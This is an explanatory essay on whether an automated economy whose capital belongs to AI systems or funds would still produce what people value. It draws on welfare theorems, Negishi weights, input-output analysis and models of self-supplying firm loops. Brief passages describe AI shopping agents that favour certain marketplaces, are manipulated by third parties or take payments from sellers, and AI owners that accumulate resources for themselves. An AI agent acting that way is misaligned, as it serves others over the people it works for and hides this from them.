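# Does production still serve what people value when capital belongs to owners who profit from something else?

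## What it means for an economy to follow what people value

In a market economy, firms decide most of what gets made, and they make what they expect to sell at a profit. The usual defence of this arrangement is that firms profit by selling people things they will pay for, so a firm that seeks profit serves people even if no one inside it means to. This defence assumes that people do the buying and own the capital (the machines, land, software, computing hardware and shares in firms that produce income). Economists have rarely had to spell out that assumption because it was true.

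In the 2016 essay *Ascended Economy?*, Scott Alexander imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes that technology can improve human life, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A parent buys one of the cars to drive a child to soccer practice. Then the company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots, and the chief executive with software that runs the business. Each replacement raises profit. Later, an investment fund run by an algorithm owns the company, and the batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials between sites. The company still sells a good product at a profit, but no person works there, owns it or buys from it.

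Of these changes, only replacing the customers affects what the batteries are for. Replacing the staff affects how they are made, but a parent still ends up with a car. Replacing the shareholders affects who receives the profit, and so who will have money to spend next year.

Alexander did not expect the whole sequence to happen, arguing that people have to fund the first firms and that those firms have to sell to people or to other firms that do. On this argument, humans should remain "stockholders of last resort" however many layers of companies lie in between, barring an accident such as two firms that sustain themselves by selling to each other. Alexander added a bracketed "is this right?" to the argument, and the doubt is fair, because the argument explains why firms start out serving people but not who will own them after a century of reinvestment.

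### How a purchase reaches the factory

In a January 2025 paper on how people could gradually lose influence over their own institutions, Jan Kulveit and colleagues used coffee to illustrate how an economy normally follows what people value. Someone who wants a cup pays a café. The café can then pay a roaster, the roaster an importer and the importer a grower, who buys fertiliser and perhaps a truck. Nobody along the way needs to know or care about the person at the counter. If enough drinkers switch to tea, the café orders fewer beans, and eventually a farmer plants something else.

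McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, formalized this chain for an economy in which no human works, even in management. In the model, what people will pay sets the prices of goods that reach consumers. Internal goods, such as the engines that go into cars, are never sold to consumers and so have no consumer price. McAllester valued them using a theorem of the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich. A production plan is optimal if no small feasible change to it would raise the value of what consumers get, measured at market prices. Under the theorem, a plan is optimal exactly when every internal good can be given a "shadow price" such that each process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit.

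Suppose a car sells for $20,000 and everything in it except the engine costs $15,000. The engine is worth $5,000. If buyers come to value cars less and the price falls to $18,000, the engine is worth $3,000, and a plant that uses $4,000 of inputs per engine should close. Whoever or whatever runs that plant needs to know only the prices of engines and inputs.

So people's purchases could in principle steer an economy that employs nobody. McAllester cautioned that the theorem describes an optimum in a static, linear model, and that an evolving economy might have vulnerabilities the model leaves out. The theorem also doesn't require the final buyers to be human. If a fund that collects server farms replaced the shoppers, the shadow prices would direct mines and factories toward producing server farms just as exactly.

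Shoppers also need money, and most people get theirs by working. Kulveit and colleagues reported that consumer spending, which is where much of output goes, was about 70% of US GDP, and that labour, which gives people the money to buy it, was about 60%. Automation could cut wages well before it changed what shops sell. After that, people's influence over production would depend on what they own or are given.

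### Consumer sovereignty

Consumer sovereignty is the claim that buyers' choices decide what an economy produces. The term goes back to the economist William Harold Hutt and his 1936 book *Economists and the Public*. According to Desmarais-Tremblay, in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty*, Hutt later recalled using it in a manuscript that circulated privately in 1931. The comparison of buying to voting is older. The American economist Frank Fetter wrote in 1905 that the market is "a democracy where every penny gives a right of vote", and Ludwig von Mises used the same image in the 1920s. A reviewer in *The Economic Journal* admitted to being unable to understand Hutt's version of the idea.

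The encyclopedia entry *Consumer Sovereignty* notes that people use the term both to describe how economies work and to state how they ought to work. Hutt intended it as an ideal against which to measure economic systems. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, adds that Hutt paid only passing attention to market efficiency and cared mainly about who exercises power in a free society. In that sense, a country could lose consumer sovereignty while its output kept growing.

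Hutt also thought that consumers were mostly poor people, and that employers were therefore their servants. That follows only if the poor together hold most of the money. Where they do not, the market is closer to an election with a property franchise. It registers wealth-weighted preferences, meaning that each buyer's wants count in proportion to the money behind them. Decades after the book, as Desmarais-Tremblay records, Hutt proposed a similar weighting for political votes in South Africa, by income or by taxes paid, to counter the effect of giving black citizens the vote.

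People also don't always buy what is good for them. Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, points out that treating consumers' choices as the measure of their welfare is an ethical judgement, and that governments reject it whenever they suppress the drug trade or make children go to school. An economy could produce exactly what its customers choose and still sell them a great deal that they would be better off without.

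### What the first welfare theorem promises

The first welfare theorem, the best-known formal result in favour of markets, shows that under certain conditions every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. In a competitive equilibrium, every market clears and no buyer or firm wants to choose differently at the prevailing prices. It is Pareto efficient if no possible rearrangement would make one person better off without making another worse off.

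The conditions are demanding. There has to be a market for everything that people care about, including goods for later delivery. Every buyer and firm has to take prices as given. Every externality, meaning a cost or benefit to people outside a transaction, has to be priced. And consumers must be "locally non-satiated," meaning that however much they have, they would prefer some small change. Hammond notes that if only this last condition fails, a weaker result still holds, namely that no other feasible outcome would make everybody better off at once.

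The proof starts with what each person buys. If they would prefer a different bundle of goods, that bundle must cost more than they can spend, or they would have bought it. The goods in any outcome that helps somebody and hurts nobody must therefore cost more in total, at current prices, than the goods people have now. But firms already choose the most valuable output they can produce at those prices, so the economy cannot produce that outcome.

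Fairness plays no part in this argument. Hammond gives the example of a dictator who consumes everything except the minimum that keeps a group of slaves alive. If no change would help a slave without making the dictator worse off, the arrangement is Pareto efficient. The theorem takes the initial distribution of property as given, and people with no property and nothing to sell have no weight in the result.

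*Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival* (Coles and Hammond, 1993) shows how people can starve even when the markets for food, land and labour all clear. It drops the textbook assumption that everyone could stay alive without trading, and models a population of small farmers who need a minimum of food and own different amounts of land, some of them none. There is enough land and labour to feed everyone, but more labour than the land can employ. If everyone lived, competition for work would push the wage to zero and leave the landless unable to buy food. In one version of the model, the wage instead settles at bare subsistence, some of the landless find work, and the rest starve. This outcome is Pareto efficient because feeding those who starve would take something from the people who own land.

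In the model, redistributing land keeps everyone alive, and so does an equal payment to every person out of an income tax. A food subsidy saves no additional lives. The landless die because they have only their labour to sell and there is too much of it. Workers who own no shares are in the same position once machines replace them.

The theorem also assumes that we have already settled whose welfare matters, with everything else in the economy serving as an instrument, as Perrier (2026) observes in *Post-AGI Economies*. An AI system that trades on its own account doesn't fit neatly into either group. Its spending affects prices whether or not its welfare counts, but an outcome that is efficient if it counts may be inefficient if it doesn't. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, question whether competition stays benign once machines compete to promote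 themselves, and describe a case in which it drives consumption down to catastrophic levels.

### What an owner earns from and what it spends on

An owner can serve what people value when it earns money but not when it spends it, or the reverse, and arguments about non-human wealth often confuse the two. Imagine an AI system that holds its own assets and earns $100 million a year by selling excellent medical care. All of that income comes from patients who wanted treatment, so the system earns it by providing something people value. If it then spends the $100 million on computing hardware for itself, it bids engineers, electricity and building land away from other uses without serving anything people want. A human who owns an arms business could be the reverse case, if their income depends on a war but they spend it on ordinary household goods.

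Korinek (2018) argued in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* that economists tend to overlook the possibility of an economy that doesn't serve people because of how they divide the world. In conventional models, humans absorb consumption spending and supply labour, while machines absorb investment spending and supply capital services. Korinek instead treated both as entities that supply something to production and absorb resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves. In such a model, an economy of machines could serve only machines, which would need to earn and spend but not to be conscious.

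Three kinds of owner matter for what follows, and they fail people in different ways.

One kind of non-human owner has wants of its own. Alexander imagined a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity with a fixed preference for mathematical research. Once no living person can claim or direct its wealth, the charity is a non-human owner, but its purchases are still final demand because it buys research for its own sake, as a person buys coffee. It affects the market as any rich customer with unusual tastes would, so if it holds 0.1% of the money, production shifts towards mathematics by roughly that much. The worry about such owners is therefore mostly about how large their share becomes.

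A pure accumulator reinvests everything and has no other use for its wealth. This need not hurt anyone at first. If it makes its money by selling food to people, it will put its profits into growing more food, and people may eat better. Problems start if its best customers are other accumulators. Owners who want only a fixed amount cause a different problem. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* illustrates this with an imaginary island economy whose owners want only ten fish and ten coconuts each. Their demand totals 200 units, but the machines could produce 10,000, so most of the machines stand idle while everyone else has no money to buy the food. These owners are satiated, which breaks one of the theorem's conditions. Accumulators would keep the machines running, though not necessarily to feed the hungry.

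A firm can also profit from harming others when its owners are humans with ordinary wants, and this requires no new technology. Alexander lists environmental devastation, slave labour and the capture of regulators among the things that corporations already do for their shareholders. Some of these are externalities. Others are appropriation, which means taking wealth from others through force, fraud or political favour instead of producing it. Giving every share in such a firm to kind and sensible people would change who receives the profits but might leave the harm unchanged.

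### Losing share and losing access

Harm to people can also be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay as rich or grow richer, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer get what they need, even if the economy grows.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) contains a clear case of relative loss. If highly capable AI systems came to make their own economic decisions but respected human property, humans and AI might accumulate physical capital side by side. The human share of this dual economy would gradually shrink, and inequality among humans might be fairly limited. As an invented example, if human income doubled while total output grew a hundredfold, people who began with all of the economy would end with 2% of it, but they would be twice as rich. People disagree about whether that would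 be a disaster. Hardly anyone would dispute that the absolute loss suffered by Coles and Hammond's landless farmers is a disaster.

A relative loss can become an absolute one through prices. Factories can make more robots and shoes, but nobody can make much more land, and Korinek identified the scarcity of such irreproducible factors as the mechanism that endangers humanity. A person with a steady income but a falling share of the world's wealth can do well for a long time, until richer bidders drive up the price of farmland and therefore food.

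Someone who has to judge a particular economy, real or imagined, can put these questions to it in order:

1. Whose money counts when firms decide what to make?
2. Does the output end up as something that a person wants?
3. Who will hold the capital after some decades of saving and reinvestment?
4. Do the owners on paper direct what their firms do?
5. Does competition push producers towards serving people, or away from it?
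6. Can an owner gain more by harming people than by selling to them?

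## Finding out whose wants the market counts

Takashi Negishi (1960) showed in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* that a competitive market reaches the same outcome as an imaginary planner who maximizes the sum of everyone's satisfaction but gives richer people more weight.

### The weight behind each buyer

The planner decides what every firm makes and who gets it, and tries to make this total as large as resources and technology allow:

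W = α₁U₁(x₁) + α₂U₂(x₂) + … + αₙUₙ(xₙ)

There are n consumers. The bundle of goods that consumer 1 receives is x₁, and U₁(x₁) is that consumer's utility, a number that is higher for bundles the consumer prefers. The weight α₁ sets how much consumer 1's utility counts in the total. Negishi proved that the planner's choice is a competitive equilibrium when each consumer's weight is

αᵢ = 1/λᵢ

where λᵢ is the consumer's marginal utility of income, meaning the extra utility that one more dollar would bring. A dollar usually does less for someone who already has many of them, so λ is small for the rich and their weight is large.

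Negishi's proof begins with arbitrary weights. For any set of them, the planner's best plan implies a price for each good, equal to the amount that one more unit would add to W. At those prices firms earn as much as they can and every market clears, but the plan gives some consumers bundles that cost more than their income and others bundles that cost less. Negishi raised the weights of consumers with money left over, lowered the weights of those who overspent, and used a fixed-point theorem to show that some set of weights balances every budget. These weights come from the requirement that each person's consumption match what that person can afford, not from anyone's moral judgment or choice.

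The proof assumes that firms have no economies of scale. Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, so the result is a benchmark and probably only a rough description of an economy with a lot of software.

How much more weight the market gives the rich depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a person spends more. Economists often assume that utility rises with the logarithm of spending, so that 10% more spending is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to the person's spending. The person's weight is the inverse of that value, so it is proportional to their spending, and someone who spends $100,000 a year counts ten times as much as someone who spends $10,000. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, derived a version of this result from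 the psychological finding that people notice changes in proportion to what they already have, and summed it up as "one dollar, one vote". They attribute the inequality to the initial distribution of property, which they say the market merely takes as given.

A common objection is that different people's utilities have no common unit. If so, the weights are partly arbitrary, since doubling the numbers that represent one person's utility halves that person's weight and leaves the outcome unchanged. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest using the smallest change a person can notice as the unit, which gives humans a rough common scale. An extra dollar a day is a large change for someone who is starving and too small to notice for someone who lives on $500 a day. It is hard to see how this unit would apply to a fund that collects server farms. The fund still gets a weight for its money, whether or not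 it can feel anything, because U only has to rank bundles in Negishi's formula.

The choice of weights can change practical advice. In *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, Lang (2025) replaced the Negishi weights in RICE, a model of the climate and the world economy, with equal weights for everyone. The best single world carbon price for 2025 rose by about 15%. When Lang also let rich countries face higher carbon prices than poor ones, total emissions were 21% lower than under the Negishi weights. The single price rose mainly because of Africa, whose people count for less under Negishi weights because they have less to spend. Africa suffers the most from further warming, and its preferred carbon price is more than twice that of the United States.

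### A growing customer that is not a person

In an invented economy, buyers spend $1,000 billion a year, of which people spend $900 billion and a non-human owner spends $100 billion. People put 90% of their money into food, housing and care, and 10% into electricity. The owner puts 70% into computing hardware, which it wants for its own sake, and 30% into electricity. Some decades later the economy is four times as large, and people and the owner each spend $2,000 billion in the same proportions as before.

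| Output (billions of dollars) | Earlier | Share | Later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, housing and care | 810 | 81% | 1,800 | 45% |
| Electricity | 120 | 12% | 800 | 20% |
| Computing hardware | 70 | 7% | 1,400 | 35% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 100% |

People's share of spending has fallen from 90% to 50%, but they spend 122% more than before. If prices have stayed the same, they consume more than twice as much as before, so their disempowerment is only relative. That assumption is doubtful for land and other things that nobody can make more of.

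The change looks larger to a firm choosing what to build next, because the owner accounts for 1,900 of the 3,000 in new spending, or 63%. Non-human owners could account for most of the growth in spending long before they did most of the spending, and a firm that wanted to expand would study their needs first.

The example also fits a standard model, the Fisher market, in which buyers with fixed budgets compete for a fixed supply of goods. *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024) restates a result that Eisenberg and Gale published in 1959. If doubling all of a buyer's goods doubles that buyer's utility, the equilibrium maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the buyers' utilities, each weighted by that buyer's budget. If we treat people as one buyer, the market first maximizes 900 log U(people) + 100 log U(owner), and later both weights are 2,000. If there are 100 million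 people throughout, the owner at first counts for as much as 11 million of them, and later for as much as all of them.

### Purchases as votes in an automated economy

Nothing so far depends on who does the work, so the weighting by wealth also applies to the fully automated economy that McAllester described.

The model consists of processes, each of which uses up some goods and makes others. The net output of good i is

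xᵢ = eᵢ + Σₖ zₖ(outₖᵢ − inₖᵢ)

where eᵢ is the natural supply, zₖ is the rate at which process k runs, and outₖᵢ and inₖᵢ are the amounts of good i that the process makes and uses when it runs at a rate of one. If pᵢ is the price at which consumers buy exactly what is on offer, the goods that reach them are worth Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ, the total by which Kantorovich's theorem judges a plan.

With sᵢ as the shadow price of a good that never reaches consumers, the theorem's break-even condition is that Σᵢ (pᵢ + sᵢ)(outₖᵢ − inₖᵢ) is zero for every process in use and zero or less for every idle one. At the optimum, a central computer that optimized everything at once would run the same plants as many separate agents seeking profit.

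McAllester compared consumers' purchases to votes on what to produce, because purchases set the prices pᵢ. But the same shoppers with the same tastes would set different prices if someone moved money from one to another. In *The Affluent Society* (first published in 1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1998) gave the example of mink pelts, whose price reflects what a rich minority will pay. Suppose a laboratory can use the same ingredients to make either a dose of medicine or a bottle of perfume. A patient who can spare only $50 offers it for the medicine, and a rich customer offers $300 for the perfume. Making the perfume is then optimal in Kantorovich's sense, and the shadow prices guide the laboratory's suppliers accordingly. If the two had equal incomes, the patient would probably outbid the customer.

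Equal incomes therefore matter a great deal to the claim that such an economy serves people. McAllester acknowledged that the needs of the poor are more pressing and perhaps deserve extra weight. He suggested that prices would better reflect human value if all consumers had the same universal basic income, but then set fairness aside to concentrate on the mathematics. *Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities* (2018) contains a simple proof that a market cannot avoid favoring richer buyers. If two buyers want a single good equally but have different budgets, the one with more money must get more of it, whereas weighting their utilities equally would split it evenly.

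A basic income would make incomes equal only if nobody had any other income. In a fully automated economy, all other income would come from owning capital or natural resources, so equal incomes would require that no consumer own more than any other. Even then, as McAllester noted, a sick person may need more than a healthy one.

Consumers can also vote with their money only for goods they have been offered. McAllester's model assigns a consumer price of zero to any other good. A plan can therefore count as optimal even if it leaves out something people would gladly buy.

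### Whether purchases reveal what people value

Even if incomes were equal, the argument would assume that people buy what they value. Galbraith (1958) thought this became less plausible as a society grew richer. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of the same book, he argued that producers increasingly create the wants they satisfy. They do this passively when one person's new car makes the neighbours want one, and actively when they advertise. Advertising spending totalled about $110 billion in 1987, according to a later edition.

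Galbraith imagined a man who wakes every morning to demons that fill him with a passion for silk shirts or orange squash. If the demons come on their own, we should be glad someone makes the shirts. If he raised them himself, and each purchase stirs them up further, he might do better with fewer demons. In the same way, satisfying a want doesn't justify production if production created the want. Galbraith concluded that we can no longer assume people are better off when output is higher. He also took the need for persuasion as evidence that a want isn't urgent, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food.

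Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepted that people learn nearly all their wants by seeing what is available, except perhaps those for food, shelter and sex. He rejected Galbraith's conclusion that learned wants are therefore unimportant. Nobody wanted novels before novels existed, so by Galbraith's reasoning a taste for Jane Austen would be worthless, and a teacher who taught a pupil to enjoy her novels would be doing something suspect.

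Hayek also distinguished influencing wants from determining them. Every producer tries to make people want its goods, but so do its rivals, and friends and neighbours have more influence than any producer. The consumer still chooses among all the offers. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could decide what consumers will want, but he denied that any producer could.

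Hayek seems right that the origin of a want tells us little about its worth. But Galbraith's worry doesn't depend entirely on origins, because people can regret a want they have acquired. Many smokers wish they had never started, while people who have learned to love Jane Austen are usually glad they did. Hayek's other argument depends on many independent sources competing for a person's attention, which could change. It would be weaker for someone who saw the world mostly through one company's software.

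Another complaint is that satisfying people's wants may not do them any good, wherever those wants come from. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that markets allocate resources by ability to pay and respond to wants, which advertising shapes, rather than needs. People don't always want, or even recognize, what would most improve their lives in the long run.

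A transfer of income would help someone with diabetes who cannot afford insulin, and it would do so within the market. It would not make someone better off who already has the money and spends it on cigarettes. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might make it possible to allocate resources by need, through universal public services, with citizens deliberating and voting on the options. But then somebody has to decide what other people need. Hayek accused Galbraith of wanting to coerce people into spending their income on purposes Galbraith approved of. The same charge applies to allocating resources by need, though public deliberation and voting at least partly answer it.

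*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that purchase data don't show whether someone bought something because of a lasting value, an impulse, social pressure or an addiction. Economists have tried to correct for this, for instance by leaving out choices that people make while addicted. The paper replies that somebody must first decide which choices to leave out, and that purchase data cannot settle this.

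One alternative is to ask people. Edelman and colleagues describe a method in which a language model interviews participants about what they pay attention to when they make a hard choice, and the participants then judge which of these considerations are wiser. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result fair, even if their own value had not won. The questions concerned matters such as how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, which is very different from deciding how many refrigerators to build. Interviews remove the weighting by wealth, but they also remove the price. A purchase is informative because the buyer has to pay for one thing and give up another.

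### Detached and antagonistic activity

Edelman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of profitable activity that do people little good. Human-detached activity has little connection to anyone's well-being, and their example is zero-sum financial speculation. Human-antagonistic activity, such as selling addictive products or running manipulative social media, works against the people it affects.

Two trading firms would be engaged in detached activity if each spent $100 million to react to news a millionth of a second before the other. Whatever one gained from being faster, the other would lose. Savers and borrowers would notice nothing if both firms slowed down by the same amount. The race would injure nobody directly, but it would use engineers and equipment that could have made something people want.

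Social media illustrates the antagonistic kind. A person joins a network to feel close to friends. The recommendation software records that wish only as time spent on the site, the company turns the time into a count of daily users, and investors see quarterly revenue. If compulsive scrolling raises those numbers more than friendship does, the company will earn more by encouraging the scrolling. Users may become lonelier while every figure the company reports improves.

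Both kinds can flourish no matter who owns the capital, but they call for different responses. A tax on detached activity would mostly free up resources, whereas people hooked on a harmful product might pay a tax on it and keep using it.

Edelman and colleagues give examples of the two kinds but no test for telling them apart from useful business. It helps to imagine the activity stopping for everyone at once, and to ask who would miss it after a year. Some cases stay hard:

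- A speculator who buys grain after a good harvest and sells it in a shortage makes money purely from a change in price, but also moves food from a time of plenty to a time of hunger.
- A brewery sells the same beer to people who enjoy a glass with dinner and to people who cannot stop drinking.
- An AI companion may comfort someone who has nobody to talk to, and may also make that person less likely to look for anybody.
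- A non-human owner that pays for mathematical research for its own sake isn't serving any person's wants, yet the results might improve medical scanners twenty years later.

The answer differs among the brewery's customers, so no single label fits the whole firm. For the mathematical research, nobody can know the answer at the time of purchase. An economy's output therefore doesn't divide cleanly into what serves people and what fails them, and any estimate of the detached share should have a wide margin of error.

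### When software does the shopping

People may also stop making purchases themselves. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider AI agents that act as "proxy consumers", choosing or buying on someone's behalf. The money still belongs to the person, so the agent doesn't count as a non-human owner. In Negishi's formula, the person keeps their weight α, but the agent's estimate of their utility replaces their actual utility U.

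The estimate will be imperfect because nobody can spell out in advance what they would prefer among millions of possible purchases. Hadfield and Koh distinguish two kinds of damage. The person may get the wrong goods even if prices stay the same, just as if they had chosen badly themselves. And if enough agents err, prices may stop reflecting what people want, which would mislead producers and affect shoppers who never used an agent.

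They give two conditions that together rule out the damage to prices. The market must be large enough that no single consumer has much effect on prices, and the agents' mistakes must be independent of each other and average out to zero.

Suppose a million people each want 10 kilos of coffee a year, and their agents typically miss by 2 kilos, some too high and some too low, independently of one another. Many people will get the wrong amount, but the errors nearly cancel in the total. Total orders will typically be off by about 2,000 kilos in 10 million, or 0.02%, so coffee growers will plant about the right amount. If instead all the agents run on the same model, and it overestimates everyone's taste for coffee by half a kilo, each person's order will typically be closer to what they want, but total orders will be 5% too high and growers will plant too much.

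Independence is the condition most likely to fail, since agents that run on the same model will tend to make the same mistakes. Biased agents don't meet the conditions either. Hadfield and Koh mention agents that systematically favour certain marketplaces and agents that a third party has manipulated.

Liang (2025) studies AI "clones" that search for a partner on a person's behalf. If people differ in enough ways, small errors in the clones' picture of them add up, and meeting just two people in person works better than having a clone search an unlimited number. Homes, schools and doctors differ in many more ways than coffee does, so letting software choose them may be riskier.

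Hadfield and Koh describe models in which distorted choices push prices down enough to leave consumers better off despite the mistakes. For example, suppose an agent refuses to pay more than $90 for a jacket its owner would have bought for $100. If enough agents do this, the seller may settle for $90. Conversely, *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models agents that already know how much each consumer would pay for quality, and finds that firms may respond with price changes that offset what consumers gain from better matches. So a trial in which a few hundred shoppers get better products from an agent doesn't show what would happen once sellers knew that everyone had one.

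A manipulated agent is a more serious threat than a clumsy one. Hayek answered Galbraith that consumers face many competing attempts to persuade them and can still choose among the offers. But a person who leaves the choice to one agent sees few of those offers, and a seller who can influence the agent doesn't need to persuade the person. Competition might help. *The Agentic Economy* (2025) argues that if consumers' agents could deal directly with businesses' agents, platforms such as Amazon would lose much of their market power, and that low switching costs would force intermediaries to compete fiercely. With that kind of competition, users could also leave an agent that took payments from sellers, if they noticed. But most people will hire an agent to avoid comparing offers themselves, so they may never find out.

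## Tracing whether production ends in something a person wants

Firms sell much of what they make to other firms. In the third quarter of 2024, US producers were selling goods and services at a rate of $50.9 trillion a year. GDP, which leaves out whatever firms use up in making other things, was $29.3 trillion. The remaining $21.6 trillion included the electricity that steel mills bought. Some of that electricity helped make hospital beds and some helped make more steel mills, and nobody could work out the proportions from a mill's own accounts.

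### Following output to its final use

Economists work them out with an input-output table, the method for which Wassily Leontief won the Nobel prize in economics. Leontief (1973), in *Structure of the World Economy*, pictured an economy as a web of processes, each of which absorbs some goods and produces others. The table lists what every industry sells to every other industry. Extra columns hold the sales that leave the web, and an extra row holds value added, which is what each industry pays out in wages, profits and taxes. An invented economy with three industries might look like this, in billions of dollars:

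| Seller | To steel makers | To machine makers | To food producers | To households | To investment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 0 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Machines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Food | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Value added | 60 | 60 | 180 | | | 300 |

Machine makers turn $40 billion of steel into $100 billion of machines, so each dollar's worth of machines takes 40 cents of steel. A dollar's worth of food takes 10 cents of steel, mostly for cans. Leontief called such coefficients "cooking recipes". If A is the full set of recipes, x the list of outputs and y the list of sales that leave the web, then

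x = Ax + y

In this equation, industries use some of each good and final buyers get the rest. Solving it gives x = y + Ay + A²y + …, which adds up the goods that final buyers take, the inputs into those goods, the inputs into those inputs, and so on back to the mine. A statistician can use the series to assign every ton of steel to a final purchase. In the invented economy, a third of the steel goes toward making food and two thirds toward making machines bought as investments.

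The recipes describe how firms produce now. Leontief noted that economists were increasingly supplementing past sales figures with engineering data. They would need to do this even more if software redesigned factories every year.

### Why investment is the difficult entry

The tracing stops at investment, which statisticians count as final demand alongside household spending. A firm that buys a machine to make goods for sale doesn't want the machine for its own sake, so the purchase isn't final demand in the strict sense.

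Capital investment is too large to ignore. *Method for endogenizing capital in the United States Environmentally-Extended Input-Output model* (Miller, Berrill et al., 2019) reports that Americans put about a fifth of GDP each year into buildings, machinery, software and other capital. *Endogenising capital in multi-regional input-output models*, a thesis on the environmental effects of capital goods, puts the global share at 24% of final demand in 2007.

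The table records which industries make capital goods but not which industries use them. If food producers bought $90 billion of the machines in the table and steel makers bought the other $10 billion, most of the machines would be tractors and canning lines, and people could expect to eat better. The table would look the same if food producers bought only $10 billion and steel and machine makers bought $90 billion to expand their own plants.

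Ye, Miroudot and Meng, in *Endogenizing Capital in the Value-Added Analysis of Trade*, fill the gap with a second table that shows which industry supplies capital goods to which. They turn it into a set of coefficients K, just as Leontief turned the first table into A, and take investment out of final demand:

x = (A + K)x + c

Here c is what remains, mainly purchases by households and governments. Their example of what the ordinary table misses is ASML, a Dutch company whose machines print computer chips. The Netherlands supplies few of the materials that go into chips, so its role in chipmaking hardly shows up until the machines are counted. Some countries, such as Japan, publish the second table, but statisticians have to estimate it for most of the world.

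This correction can be too reassuring because it counts this year's investment as a cost of this year's products. Households in the invented economy buy only food, so the equation assigns every machine to food, whoever bought it and even if the machine makers never meant to supply another farm. As long as the machines contribute something to what people buy, the arithmetic traces the whole economy back to people, even if they get only 1% of it. To find out whether investment serves them, we have to check whether they get more in later years.

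### Two firms that supply each other

In the extreme case, a group of firms sells nothing to people. *Ascended Economy?* describes a company that needs only steel and makes only mining robots, and another that needs only mining robots and makes only steel. Each will sell its product for money or trade it for the other's on good enough terms. The two could keep expanding until they filled the universe with steel and robots that no person wanted.

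Alexander argued that such a loop should arise only by accident, since companies are created to sell to people or to companies that sell to people. A very rich person could pay to set up a loop but would have no reason to, and no company would develop one on purpose because nobody wants one.

McAllester's model of a fully automated economy supports this argument when only consumers' purchases set prices. If the two companies use up each other's entire output, they still need ore that could have gone into cars. People want cars, so the ore has a positive shadow price. Together, the companies consume valuable ore and deliver nothing to anyone else, so at least one of them must lose money at shadow prices. By Kantorovich's theorem, a plan that keeps a loss-making process running isn't optimal.

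But that model is static, and nobody in it invests. An owner who wants to be as rich as possible in fifty years has good reason to fund a loop if it grows faster than any other investment. Pure accumulators would therefore create the demand for loops that Alexander thought was missing. People might create some of it too, if each generation put off spending because waiting would make it richer. As long as people are the ultimate shareholders, they can at least end the wait by paying themselves a dividend.

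Alexander also worried about accidents. Two pricing algorithms that reacted to each other once pushed the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million. Accidents could also happen gradually. If a hundred layers of companies lay between a mine and a shopper, and each served the next slightly badly, the mine might end up doing something quite unrelated to what the shopper wanted. If each layer were 99% faithful to what the next one wanted and the errors compounded, the whole chain would be only 37% faithful to what the shopper wanted. Errors shouldn't compound like this in an ordinary supply chain, because a coffee roaster who gets the wrong beans changes importers. They are more likely to build up where a buyer can't judge what it is buying, or no longer depends on sales to anyone further down the chain.

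### What the loop produces and who gets it

Suppose that making one robot takes 0.4 units of steel, making one unit of steel takes 0.4 robots, and each input is used up within the period. People want steel for houses and robots for housework. If the companies start with 100 units of each and reinvest everything, the 100 units of steel become 250 robots and the 100 robots become 250 units of steel. Output grows 2.5-fold every period.

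If people take 20% of each good, the remaining 80 units become 200, so output doubles. If they take 60%, the remaining 40 become 100, and output stays the same. If they take 70%, the remaining 30 become 75, and output falls.

| Share of output that people take | Growth per period | Output of each good after five periods | Amount people then receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5-fold | 9,766 | 0 |
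| 20% | 2-fold | 3,200 | 640 |
| 40% | 1.5-fold | 759 | 304 |
| 60% | none | 100 | 60 |

People who take 20% start with a third as much as people who take 60%, but after five periods they receive more than ten times as much. A low share of consumption can therefore be very good for consumers, as long as the gains eventually go to them. In the first row, growth is fastest but consumers receive nothing.

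The mathematician John von Neumann analysed economies of this kind in a paper that he first presented at Princeton in 1932. In the English version, von Neumann (1945), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, considered any number of goods that are made from one another, and asked how fast the whole system could grow without changing its proportions. Process i uses aᵢⱼ units of good j, makes bᵢⱼ units of it, and runs at an intensity xᵢ. Good j has the price yⱼ. With α as the growth factor and β as the interest factor (1.05 if interest is 5%), the two main conditions are

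α Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ ≤ Σᵢ bᵢⱼxᵢ for every good j

β Σⱼ aᵢⱼyⱼ ≥ Σⱼ bᵢⱼyⱼ for every process i

The first condition is that the economy cannot use more of a good than it has made, and the second is that no process can earn more than the going rate of interest. For steel and robots, the first means that the growth factor can be at most 1/0.4 = 2.5, and the second means that the interest factor must be at least 2.5. Von Neumann proved that a solution always exists and that the two factors are equal in every solution. Money invested in the loop therefore grows at the same rate as the loop.

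People appear in von Neumann's model only as inputs. Workers' food enters a process the same way fuel does, and all income beyond bare necessities goes back into production. *Introducing Formalism in Economics* compares these workers to draft animals. If robots replaced the workers and electricity replaced their food, the equations would have the same form.

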